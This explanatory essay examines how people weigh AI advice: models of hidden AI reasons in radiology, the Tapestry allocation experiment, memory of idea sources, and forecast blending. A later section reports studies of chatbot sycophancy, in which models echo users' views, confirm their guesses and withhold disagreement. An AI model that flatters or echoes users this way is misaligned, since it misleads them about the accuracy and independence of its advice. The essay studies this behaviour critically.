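In theory, they can be. In the 2026 version of *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li and colleagues model an expert who would reject an AI's advice if she saw the reasons for it, but would accept it if she did not. A field experiment at a fashion company suggests the same, although its staff seem to have had other motives too.

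Unlike blending, which can hide whether someone deferred to the algorithm, the main version of this model hides only the AI's reasons. An evaluator sees the expert's first answer, the AI's recommendation and the expert's final answer, and so can tell when the expert deferred. The AI's reasons are harder to recover than the algorithm's number in a simple average, because they can't be calculated from the recommendation.

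### Two reasons to disagree

Suppose a radiologist checks each scan for two warning signs, an abnormal shape and an abnormal density. In any one patient, only one of these signs shows whether there is cancer. She can miss a sign that is there or rely on the irrelevant one. Li and colleagues call the skills that prevent these mistakes attention and comprehension, respectively. The AI can make the same mistakes. In the basic model, neither the radiologist nor the AI ever sees a sign that isn't there.

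The radiologist thinks shape is what matters in this patient. The density looks abnormal to her but the shape looks normal, so she decides there is no cancer. The AI recommends a cancer diagnosis.

The AI may have detected an abnormal shape that she missed. Li and colleagues call this an attention difference. If she learns of it, she always changes her mind, however skilled she is, because she now knows that both signs are abnormal and that one of them must be the one that matters.

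Or the AI may have found the shape normal, as she did, but treated density as the relevant sign. This is a comprehension difference. It gives her no new fact about the scan, so she has to decide whether she or the AI is better at judging which sign matters. She gives way only if her comprehension is below a certain level, *p*. The paper's formula for that level simplifies to:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = [*q* / (1 − *q*)] × (*N* + *m*) / (*G* − *m*)

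Here *q* is the AI's comprehension, the probability that it relies on the right sign. *N* is the odds against the irrelevant sign being abnormal, *G* is the odds against cancer, and *m* is the probability that the radiologist and the AI would both miss the same abnormal sign.

For one chart, Li and colleagues assume that 24.7 per cent of patients have the disease and that the irrelevant sign is abnormal in 23.0 per cent. The expert notices 81.9 per cent of abnormal signs and the AI 91.6 per cent, and the AI relies on the right sign 77.5 per cent of the time. That makes *N* 3.348, *G* 3.049 and *m* 0.0152. The right-hand side is 3.444 × 3.363 / 3.033, or 3.819, so *p* is 0.792.

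So a radiologist who picks the right sign more than 79.2 per cent of the time keeps her own view when she can see that the AI disagrees because it interprets the evidence differently. The threshold is close to the AI's 77.5 per cent because she is mostly comparing how often each of them picks the right sign. It is slightly higher because the disease is a little more common than a misleading sign, so an abnormal sign favours a diagnosis of cancer.

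Li and colleagues find some support for the distinction in research by Lebovitz and co-authors, in which radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer than for breast imaging. Diagnosing lung cancer depends mostly on spotting the nodule, while breast imaging depends more on interpreting what is visible. This fits the model, but the two tasks differ in other ways that could also affect how much radiologists rely on AI.

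### What she infers from a bare recommendation

Now suppose the radiologist has a comprehension of 82 per cent, just above the threshold, and the AI gives her its recommendation without any reasons. She has to estimate how likely each reason is. With the values from the chart, the model's formulas give these figures:

| Why the AI recommends a cancer diagnosis | How likely this reason is | Chance of cancer if she knew it was the reason |
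|---|---|---|
| It relied on the density, which she had dismissed | 85.5% | 45.6% |
| It detected an abnormal shape that she missed | 14.5% | 100% |

Without knowing the reason, she averages over both:

(0.855 × 0.456) + (0.145 × 1) = 0.535

She diagnoses cancer when its probability is at least 50 per cent. If the AI showed her that it had relied on the density, the probability would be 46 per cent and she would keep her answer. A recommendation without an explanation raises it to 54 per cent, so she switches. The possibility that she overlooked something is enough to persuade her, even though there is an 85 per cent chance that she did not. Li and colleagues call this the averaging effect.

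A recommendation without reasons persuades a radiologist only if her comprehension is 84.6 per cent or lower. Radiologists whose comprehension is between 79.2 and 84.6 per cent would therefore follow the AI if it gave no reasons, but resist if they could see that it had only interpreted the same scan differently.

The size of that range depends on how many abnormal signs the radiologist notices. If she noticed only 70 per cent of them, she would have more reason to suspect that she had missed something, and the range would stretch from 79.4 to 88.2 per cent. If she noticed them all, the range would disappear, because she would know that any disagreement was about interpretation.

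Experts with very good comprehension, however, tend to discount a bare recommendation if they have already seen and dismissed one of the signs, but they still change their minds when an AI shows them something they missed. With these values, an AI wins more disagreements by explaining itself when the person's comprehension is above about 94 per cent.

The direction of the disagreement also matters. Suppose the radiologist diagnoses cancer because of one abnormal sign and the AI recommends an all-clear. If the AI shows that it relied on the other sign, it can persuade her when her comprehension is below 75.7 per cent. If it gives no explanation, it persuades her only when her comprehension is below 70.9 per cent. Below that level, she accepts the unexplained all-clear even when the AI missed the sign she saw, a mistake that an explanation would have exposed.

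The result also depends on which kind of mistake is typical. If people and AI sometimes saw signs that weren't there but never missed real ones, hiding the reasons would make a cancer recommendation less persuasive. A radiologist who never misses an abnormal shape would dismiss an AI's report of one she hadn't seen as a false alarm. She would find the AI more persuasive if it had seen the same signs as she had but interpreted them differently.

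Real experts make both kinds of mistake. Li and colleagues extend their original result to cases where false alarms are rare enough, but their proof sets a very strict limit. With the chart's values, it guarantees the result only if fewer than about seven in a million normal signs look abnormal. The result may well hold at higher rates, but the proof doesn't show how high they can be.

### What hiding the reasons costs

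The radiologist with a comprehension of 82 per cent is easier to persuade when she cannot see the AI's reasons, but she is also less accurate. With the chart's values, hiding the reasons leads her to make about seven more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients. She wants to be right and has nobody to impress, so she would have used the reasons to improve her diagnoses.

About five of those mistakes happen when she disagrees with the AI and follows it, but would have done better to resist. The other two happen when she and the AI agree. For example, she sees neither sign and decides there is no cancer. The AI detects an abnormal shape but relies on the density, which looks normal, so it also recommends an all-clear. If she could see what the AI had detected, she would put the chance of cancer at 59 per cent and change her diagnosis. From the recommendation alone, she learns only that the AI agrees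 with her, which leaves her estimate at about 2 per cent.

These cases are easy to overlook when a hospital evaluates an AI by how often doctors accept its advice. If a doctor accepts an all-clear that doesn't mention a sign the AI detected, the hospital counts it as a success, even though knowing about the sign would have changed her mind.

An expert who only wants to be right could benefit in one way from an AI that gives no reasons, because it may prompt her to look again at the scan or order another test. Li and colleagues construct an example in which this makes her more accurate overall. But the AI in that example never notices any abnormal sign, so the example is weak evidence about the good diagnostic AI a hospital would want to buy.

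### When someone is judging the expert

The balance can change when the radiologist cares about her reputation. In this part of the model, she cares only about looking skilled, as the workers in Weitzner's model do. Highly skilled radiologists always know which sign matters and less skilled ones sometimes don't, but both are equally attentive. The evaluator sees what the radiologist saw and which sign she relied on, as if the radiologist had to write up her analysis before consulting the AI. If the AI gives reasons, the evaluator sees those too.

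Suppose the AI's reasons show that it disagrees with a radiologist because they interpret the case differently. Highly skilled radiologists are right to keep their answers. Less skilled ones would be more accurate if they switched, because the AI interprets cases better than they do. But if only they switched, switching would reveal their lower skill, so they keep their answers too.

If the AI gives no reasons, even a highly skilled radiologist may switch to its answer, since she knows that she sometimes misses signs. A less skilled colleague can then switch too without revealing how much she understands, and would look bad only if she refused the advice.

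If 30 per cent of radiologists are highly skilled, the evaluator correctly puts the chance that this one is highly skilled at 30 per cent, whether or not the AI gives reasons. Hiding the reasons changes which answer the radiologists give, but in each case they all give the same one, so the evaluator can't learn anything about their skill from their decisions.

For this to work, the AI has to be very good. A radiologist with perfect comprehension who gets a bare recommendation to diagnose cancer knows that either she missed the relevant sign or the AI relied on the irrelevant one. If she has seen the irrelevant sign herself, she switches only when

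(chance that she misses a sign) × (chance of cancer) ≥ (chance that the AI relies on the wrong sign) × (chance of no cancer)

With the chart's values, the left-hand side is 0.181 × 0.247, or 0.045. The AI must therefore rely on the wrong sign in less than about 6 per cent of cases, so its comprehension must be at least 94.1 per cent. The AI in the chart reaches only 77.5 per cent.

Li and colleagues also assume that the less skilled radiologist's comprehension is worse than the AI's, but not so much worse that an explained all-clear could lead her to drop a cancer diagnosis. If the AI's comprehension is 95 per cent and the chart's other values stay the same, hers has to be between 94.5 and 95 per cent, which is a very small difference in skill for a reputation to depend on. If the irrelevant sign were abnormal in only 10 per cent of patients, her comprehension could be anywhere from 86.5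 to 95 per cent.

Less skilled radiologists become more accurate when they cannot see the AI's reasons, while highly skilled ones become less accurate. Li and colleagues prove that hiding the reasons raises average accuracy if highly skilled experts are rare enough. How rare they must be depends heavily on the values used in the model, as two cases calculated from their formulas show. Both cases set the AI's comprehension at 95 per cent.

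| | Misleading signs common | Misleading signs rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose irrelevant sign is abnormal | 23% | 10% |
| Less skilled radiologist's comprehension | 94.7% | 87% |
| Change in her accuracy when the AI hides its reasons | +0.1 points | +2.2 points |
| Change in a highly skilled radiologist's accuracy | −1.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Average accuracy rises if the highly skilled make up less than | 11% | 81% |

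A hospital could therefore be right to hide the AI's reasons from one department and wrong to hide them from another, even if both use the same AI.

An evaluator who later learns the correct diagnosis can reward accuracy, which gives less skilled radiologists some reason to follow an AI that explains itself. Hiding the AI's reasons still improves accuracy if these radiologists care enough about their reputation. But it may not help where audits or documentation rules make it hard to fake a well-founded refusal. Highly skilled radiologists could then stand out by resisting the AI, and the less skilled would have nobody to imitate.

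Li and colleagues suggest that a radiology system could report an overall risk score instead of flagging features that the doctor has already dismissed. They see this as useful where people can't hide their use of AI. In Texas, for example, Senate Bill 1188 requires health practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. They would still have to do so if the AI reported only a risk score.

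A hospital could also average the radiologist's own estimate into the AI's unexplained score. If nobody stored the separate inputs, the evaluator might be unable to tell why the AI disagreed or how far the radiologist had deferred to it.

### The experiment at Tapestry

At Tapestry, the New York company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared two algorithms that advised the allocators.

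For half of the decisions, allocators got recommendations from a simple formula, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they got them from a machine-learning model that was much harder to follow and used 16 weeks of data, along with information such as promotions and holidays. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that both algorithms gave advice that conflicted with the allocators' first judgements.

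Allocators accepted the machine-learning model's advice more often when they felt very uncertain about demand, and they did their job better with it, even though the two algorithms performed about equally well. Overruling the simple formula led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Brown gives no figures for the size of these effects, so it is hard to judge how much they matter.

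To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. Allocators who got a surprising number from the simple formula tried to work out where it had come from. They made up explanations linking the sales figures to the recommendation, decided that their own understanding of the situation was more reliable than the formula, and overruled it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

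This fits one part of Li and colleagues' model well. An allocator who knows that a recommendation comes from three weeks of sales can look at the same sales and conclude that it reflects nothing she missed. With the machine-learning model, she can't rule out that the recommendation draws on something she hasn't seen. But here her suspicion would often have been correct, because the machine-learning model did use more data. She may have trusted it because of the extra data rather than because its workings were hidden.

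The allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. According to the interviews, this reassured them when they couldn't check the advice themselves. The experiment compared a transparent formula with an opaque model that also used more data and had colleagues' backing, so it can't separate the effects of these three differences. A cleaner test would give two groups the same recommendations from the same model, tell both who built it, and show only one group the reasons.

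The model's warning about accuracy assumes that experts interpret explanations correctly, but the allocators at Tapestry seem to have been overconfident, so the better results there don't contradict it. Li and colleagues note that overconfidence makes people even more resistant to a difference of interpretation they can see. Hiding the reasons might therefore improve decisions even where nobody is protecting a reputation, because people would misuse the reasons if they saw them. Neither Brown nor the paper's abstract mentions reputational concern as a cause.

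Li and colleagues also cite a study by Clement and co-authors on drugs that prevent organ rejection, in which decision-makers followed an AI's recommendations more closely when it didn't explain individual cases. That comparison is closer to the model because it concerns the reasons for a particular piece of advice.

### Can explanations make people more willing to accept advice?

Some explanations do seem to persuade people. Sunstein and Reisch, in *Do people like algorithms?*, asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Without further information, they were about equally divided. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm produced a large shift in its favour. Sunstein and Reisch call their findings "highly preliminary".

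Their result is compatible with the averaging effect. Someone who learns that an algorithm draws on thousands of past cases has more reason to think its recommendation might reflect something she missed. This is different from learning that it used the same facts in a particular case and weighted them differently. A company could tell its staff what data a system uses without explaining each recommendation, and the model gives some reason to expect this to work better than explaining everything or telling them nothing.

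More detailed explanations have a weaker record. In Bohlen and colleagues' bicycle-rental experiment, for example, charts made no significant difference. The Spanish business school IESE nevertheless advises companies to make the logic behind recommendations clear, especially when they depart from an old rule of thumb. It reasons that managers resist change, and that explanations, together with comparisons of past results, can help them accept it. This may be good advice for a manager who has never questioned the old rule, but an allocator who already has a theory about last week's sales may just use the explanation to argue with the recommendation.

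An explanation doesn't necessarily help people judge the advice they accept from an algorithm. We Count, a project of the Inclusive Design Research Centre, summarises a series of experiments in which greater transparency made people worse at spotting and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A company that measured only how often its staff followed the advice would treat those uncorrected mistakes as evidence that the explanation helped.

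## Can people tell whether they followed the AI or themselves?

People often can't tell, particularly when both they and the AI have contributed to the work. In one experiment, people wrote up a chatbot's idea in their own words, and a week later they were usually wrong about whose idea it was. People can also misjudge a chatbot's agreement, because a chatbot with access to their views may only be repeating them.

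### Why experiments ask for an answer first

Suppose the sales forecaster sees a recommendation of 120 and orders 120. She may believe she would have chosen about 120 anyway, but she can't check, because she saw the recommendation before making her own estimate and thought of any reasons for 120 only afterward.

Many experiments on advice, including Almog's, avoid this problem by recording people's own answers before showing them the advice. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) did this with pension investments. After seeing an AI's recommendation, 81 per cent of participants revised their portfolios. Most moved in the recommended direction, but they still gave considerable weight to their first choices and often made changes the AI hadn't suggested. Without the first portfolios, the researchers couldn't have told someone who moved halfway toward the advice from someone who had wanted the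 same portfolio from the start.

Ordinary software often skips this step. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) notes that search engines increasingly show AI summaries by default, and that workplace software may display a recommendation before users have formed a judgement. In its experiments, AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for being right. Someone who would otherwise have said "I don't know" has no answer of her own to give up, so she isn't strictly deferring to the AI. But if the software stores only final answers, her record looks the same as that of someone who already knew the answer.

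### When the first answer contains old advice

Even an answer someone gives before seeing the advice may be influenced by advice she saw earlier. An early experiment by Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, shows how much this can matter. They recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of their release before trial, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10.

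One group worked without advice. The others made a first estimate for every defendant. Some of them then always saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Three other groups saw the algorithm's estimate for only some defendants. The table shows how far each group's first estimates differed from the algorithm's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

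| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Difference between their first estimates and the algorithm's | Adopted the algorithm's estimate exactly, when they saw it and it differed from theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.92 | – |
| For randomly chosen defendants | 0.52 | 68.3% |
| When a trained program predicted that it would help | 0.47 | 73.5% |
| Only when it was more accurate than theirs | 0.41 | 72.3% |
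| Always | 0.32 | 30.5% |

The people who always got advice had first estimates that had moved closest to the algorithm's, although they adopted the advice less than half as often as the others (last column). A researcher who measured only the change from first to final answer would miss that influence, and this group would look the most independent.

The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero. People without advice estimated zero in 10.5 per cent of cases, and these estimates were more accurate than their estimates on average. People who always saw the algorithm's estimates almost stopped choosing zero, even in their first answers, and so gave up a kind of estimate that people made well. Those who got advice only when the program predicted it would help still chose zero 11.0 per cent of the time.

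Noti and Chen didn't ask participants where they thought their estimates came from, so the results don't rule out that some copied the algorithm's habits on purpose. Participants also got no feedback other than the algorithm's estimates. A professional who finds out what actually happened could learn from that too, and might imitate the algorithm less.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that suggests people can also adopt an AI's confidence. Participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence the AI expressed, and those who had worked with a very confident AI stayed more confident after it was gone. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

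It is hard to tell whether someone has learned a skill from an AI or just a habit. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which 289 medical students practised diagnosis with different kinds of AI support and later worked without it. Cabitza and Vicente concluded that what the students learned depended on the kind of support. But the reanalysis relies on 30 later cases in which the correct answer was always "positive", so a student who had only become more likely to answer "positive" would have seemed better at diagnosis.

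### Remembering whose idea it was

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people for five short ideas on each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For half of the problems, participants had to take their ideas from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, with the chatbot's help half of the time. About a week later, they saw their sentences again and said whether they had produced each idea, and each sentence, alone or with AI. Fewer than a tenth had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

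The researchers' statistical model gives these error rates:

| Who produced the idea | Who produced the sentence | Wrong about the idea | Wrong about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| AI | Participant | 62.3% | 21.0% |
| Participant | AI | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| AI | AI | 20.7% | 10.8% |

People who had put an AI's idea into their own words did worse than chance, since someone guessing at random would be wrong half of the time. This may be partly because, in the second session, participants saw only the sentence. More than half said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length, and a sentence that sounds like their own suggests that the idea was theirs too. The test may therefore exaggerate how badly people remember ideas, although office workers also often have only a finished report to go on.

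When participants couldn't remember whether an idea or sentence came from them or the AI, they were somewhat more likely to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right about an idea's source. When the AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, they rated their confidence about the idea's source at 80 out of 100 on average, and were hardly more confident when right than when wrong. When they had done everything themselves, they were about 11 points more confident when right.

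Numbers may be even harder to trace to their source than sentences, because a forecaster who finds "120" in last month's spreadsheet can't recognise her own style in it. Zindulka and colleagues didn't test numbers, though, and someone who makes the same forecast every week may have other ways to remember how she reached it.

A worker who leaves the AI out of a report may therefore have forgotten its part. Others remember and still don't mention it. In a 2022 study reported in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to post four postcards from New York on a website. Participants wrote one card themselves. Of the other three, one used an AI text in which they could edit up to 30 words, one used their choice of three AI texts, and one used the only AI text offered. They mostly felt that these three cards belonged to the AI, and being able to edit made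 no significant difference. Yet when they filled in the author's name, only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI for each of these cards.

The form may have contributed to this, because it left the author's name blank. In a second study, 96 people chose authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 named it. When they believed a human ghostwriter had written the card, 79 named the ghostwriter. So a company that wants to know what its staff wrote with AI would probably get better answers by listing AI as an option and asking on the day of writing rather than weeks later.

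### What is a chatbot's agreement worth?

A blended recommendation includes the user's forecast by design, but a chatbot can produce something similar without anyone planning it. Suppose the forecaster types that she expects to sell about 100 because of the roadworks and asks whether that sounds right. The chatbot may rephrase her own reasoning, and she may mistake the reply for a second opinion. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a language model's tendency to side with the user, even at the expense of accuracy.

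How much should agreement raise her confidence? Take a simpler question with only two possible answers. She is 60 per cent sure of hers, and an adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with her. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is right is now:

0.6 × *A* / (0.6 × *A* + 0.4 × *B*)

Here *A* is the chance that the adviser would agree with her if she were right, and *B* is the chance that it would agree if she were wrong.

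If the adviser judges independently, *A* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.2. The result is 0.48 / 0.56, so she should be 86 per cent sure.

Now suppose the adviser echoes her half of the time and judges independently the other half. It agrees whenever it echoes, so *A* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, and *B* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. If it agrees with her, she should be 69 per cent sure (0.54 / 0.78). If it always echoes her, *A* and *B* are both 1 and she should stay at 60 per cent.

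| How often the adviser echoes her | How often it agrees | How sure she should be if it agrees | How sure she should be if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 56% | 86% | 27% |
| Half of the time | 78% | 69% | 27% |
| Always | 100% | 60% | (never happens) |

If she mistakes the half-echoing adviser for an independent one, she will feel 86 per cent sure when it agrees with her, though she is right in only 69 per cent of those cases. Its disagreements are half as common as an independent adviser's, but they deserve as much weight, because it disagrees only when it has judged for itself.

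### How often do chatbots echo their users?

On matters of opinion, at least one recent model could realistically echo the user about half of the time. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions with two possible answers after a user had stated a view. On three sets of questions, it sided with the user between 71.7 and 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for a neutral model. If its own answer would have matched the user's half of the time, it was echoing the user in roughly 43 to 60 per cent of cases. An instruction to judge claims on their merits reduced the lowest rate of agreement from 71.7 to 54.8 per cent.

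On factual questions, a single hint from the user had much less effect. The model abandoned a correct answer less than 10 per cent of the time, even when instructed to put agreement first. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an answer changes only if the user's influence outweighs how firmly the model held it. The model may therefore have given the user's view significant weight without changing its answer, and the same hint might change the answer to a harder question. Repeated arguments also had more effect than a single hint. After a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the default GPT-5.4-mini was right on 59.6 per cent of questions, compared with 81.9 per cent when instructed to judge claims on their merits.

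Sycophancy varies at least as much in real conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people wanted personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. The classifier looked for signs such as excessive praise and a failure to push back, so these figures can't be used as echo rates in the formula. Anthropic also reports that its Opus 4.7 model had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, so measurements of one model may be a poor guide to the next.

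### What echoing does to confidence

A chatbot can mislead people this way without stating anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule about three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated how likely the guess was to be right. A chatbot then gave them another example, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all. The rule was that all three numbers were even.

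Suppose a player guesses "even numbers that go up by two" and the chatbot offers 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the real rule. Among sequences of even numbers up to 20, eight fit her guess and 1,000 fit the real rule. If the chatbot had picked an example at random from whichever rule was true, 8-10-12 would be 125 times as likely under her guess, and she would be right to become much more confident in it. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted her guess, the example gives her no evidence about which rule is true.

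| Examples the player saw | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Ordinary GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm the player's guess. Players became slightly more confident, and very few found the rule.

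The effect on confidence was less clear when people discussed politics. Naveed and Fain had 200 people talk to GPT-5.4-mini about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, their confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise didn't differ significantly between an agreeable chatbot and one that judged claims on their merits. Putting an argument into words may be enough to make people surer of it. However, confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the more critical chatbot, compared with 3.6 per cent of those with the default one. This difference is only suggestive, because the overall test across all four versions of the chatbot narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple testing.

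People can't easily protect themselves by choosing the adviser they trust most. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the critical chatbot less trustworthy than the default one, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also found that users trusted and preferred models that affirmed their views. Users may be least likely to check an answer that matches their own. In the theoretical model in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), it is enough that users check surprising answers more closely, because an unreliable chatbot can then avoid exposure by telling them what they expect.

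An AI can repeat a user's mistakes as well as her opinions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by usefulness in a survival situation, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. For every four extra wrong items in a person's first list, GPT-4o's recommendations contained about one extra wrong item. The more of a person's errors GPT-4o repeated, the worse their final ranking was. Some of this overlap may not be echoing, because the person and GPT-4o could make the same tempting mistake independently. Training people to ask for criticism and leave their own assumptions out of their questions made GPT-4o less likely to put a wrong item in the same place as they had, but didn't significantly reduce how many of their errors it repeated.

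Still, people have good reason to ask a chatbot for its view before revealing their own. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of users' behaviour and opinions with their replies to those users. Models that had independently judged a user to be in the wrong often didn't tell the user so.

The forecaster could therefore write down her 100, ask the chatbot for a forecast without mentioning that number, and then compare the two. She should tell the chatbot about the roadworks, since it needs that fact, but not how she thinks they will affect sales. She would then have a record of her own answer and an opinion that doesn't depend on it. The method may become less reliable if she uses it every week, because her first answers could drift toward the chatbot's, just as the first answers of Noti and Chen's participants drifted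 toward the algorithm's.

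## Do decisions improve when human input is blended in?

Blending in human input can improve decisions if the person knows something the algorithm doesn't and the blend gives their forecast about the right weight. Whether people accept the result is a separate question. The vending workers in Tokyo followed the algorithm slightly more once it used their forecasts, but revenue didn't rise. In Weitzner's model, accuracy improves when managers can't see the algorithm's answer, even though the algorithm uses no human input.

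### How much weight should a forecast get?

Averaging two forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose the sales forecaster is typically off by 30 and the algorithm by 20, and neither tends to be too high or too low. ("Typically" here means the square root of the average squared error.) If their mistakes are unrelated, the best weight for her forecast is:

best weight = *A*² / (*A*² + *H*²)

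*A* is the algorithm's typical error and *H* is hers. That gives 400 / 1,300, or 31 per cent, although she is clearly the worse forecaster. The blend is then typically off by about 17, which is less than the typical error of either alone.

But their errors are probably related, because both rely on the same past sales, prices and weather. A correlation of 0 would mean the errors are unrelated, and 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together. If the correlation is 0.5, her best weight drops to 14 per cent and the blend barely beats the algorithm. If it is two thirds, her best weight is zero.

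| Weight on her forecast | Typical error if mistakes are unrelated | Typical error if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (algorithm alone) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 14% | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| 30% | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 21.8 |
| 65% | 20.7 | 23.8 |
| 100% (forecaster alone) | 30.0 | 30.0 |

A company that gave her half the weight to win her over might therefore get worse forecasts than if it had left her out. Asking more people doesn't help if they all rely on the same facts. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), which proposes a correction for panels of forecasters, points out that the error from shared information doesn't shrink as the panel grows.

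### Using the same weight every time

The best weight also changes from one forecast to the next, because the forecaster only sometimes has private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, predicted that people would ignore this and average their own answer with the algorithm's at a constant weight. They call this habit naïve advice-weighting.

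Suppose the forecaster expects 100 sales at each of two shops, and the algorithm predicts 140 for both. She knows about roadworks outside the first shop but has only a hunch about the second. The first shop goes on to sell 100 and the second 140. If she gives her own forecast 30 per cent of the weight, she orders 128 for each shop, which is 28 too many for the first and 12 too few for the second. At 70 per cent she orders 112, which is 12 too many for the first and 28 too few for the second. Her average error is 20 whatever weight she chooses, as long as she uses the same one for both shops. She would have ordered the right amount for both if she had used her own forecast for the first shop and the algorithm's for the second.

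In an online experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues gave people an algorithm's predictions and asked them to predict demand for 20 products. Participants leaned toward giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent.

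In a second experiment, people were told which data the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. This helped them judge when to depart from its predictions, and their error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, participants were encouraged to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

A list of the data an algorithm uses helps a forecaster who notices that roadworks aren't on it. But someone with no information to add may just use the list to dispute the recommendation, as the allocators at Tapestry seem to have done.

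Software that always gives the forecaster's input a 30 per cent weight has the same flaw as the participants in the first experiment. Even if she accepted every recommendation it made, the company would still order 128 for the shop with the roadworks.

### Asking for the roadworks instead of the forecast

A company can avoid much of this by asking people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it lacks, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) compared the two approaches in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*.

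Suppose the forecaster thinks the roadworks will reduce sales by 30. Without them she would have predicted 130, while the algorithm predicts 140 because it reads the past sales better than she does. Her forecast of 100 is therefore 40 below the algorithm's, with 30 of the gap due to her private information about the roadworks and 10 to ordinary error. A blend that gives her forecast 30 per cent of the weight includes 30 per cent of both and recommends 128. If the company instead asks her only how the roadworks will affect sales, it can subtract her 30 from the algorithm's prediction and get a recommendation of 110.

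Ibrahim and colleagues prove in simplified models that asking people for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when they make random errors. The advantage is larger when people are erratic in using data the algorithm already has, and smaller when they are erratic in judging their private information. It disappears if they are perfectly consistent, presumably because the system can then learn how they use the shared data and correct for it. Experiments with students and online workers supported these results.

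An adjustment is also easier to attribute than a blended forecast, because the record shows that the algorithm predicted 140 and the forecaster subtracted 30.

### Do professionals know things the software doesn't?

College advisers' input probably improves decisions, though this is hard to prove. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examines a programme at Georgia State University in which software flagged students at risk and advisers decided how to help them. A randomised trial had already found that students in the programme got better grades and were more likely to graduate. But the programme also gave each adviser only about 150 students, so the trial doesn't show how much the advisers' judgement contributed.

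Schechtman and colleagues looked for pairs of students whose records at enrollment, such as school grades and test scores, were nearly identical. Software with only those records couldn't have told the two students apart. If an adviser helped one student build a degree plan and not the other, she may have known something that wasn't in the records. To test this, the researchers repeatedly swapped the advisers' actions at random within pairs and checked whether the real actions matched the students' later results better than the swapped ones did.

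Five of the 20 types of help passed the test:

| Type of help | What it was associated with |
|---|---|
| Building a degree plan | Higher grades that term |
| Recommending a schedule | Returning the next term |
| Correcting a schedule | Lower grades that term |
| Warning about progress toward the degree | Lower grades that term |
| Telling the student to book an appointment | Lower grades that term |

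Advisers may have aimed the help associated with lower grades at students who were already in trouble, so it didn't necessarily do harm. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of the advisers' actions were "potentially expertly targeted".

"Potentially" matters here because the estimate counts every use of a type of help that passed the test. Schechtman and colleagues also prove that records like these can't establish expertise by themselves. For instance, a student who asks for next term's schedule was probably coming back anyway. The researchers matched students on what the university knew at enrolment, so an adviser who only reacted to last term's grades could also pass the test, even though software can read grades.

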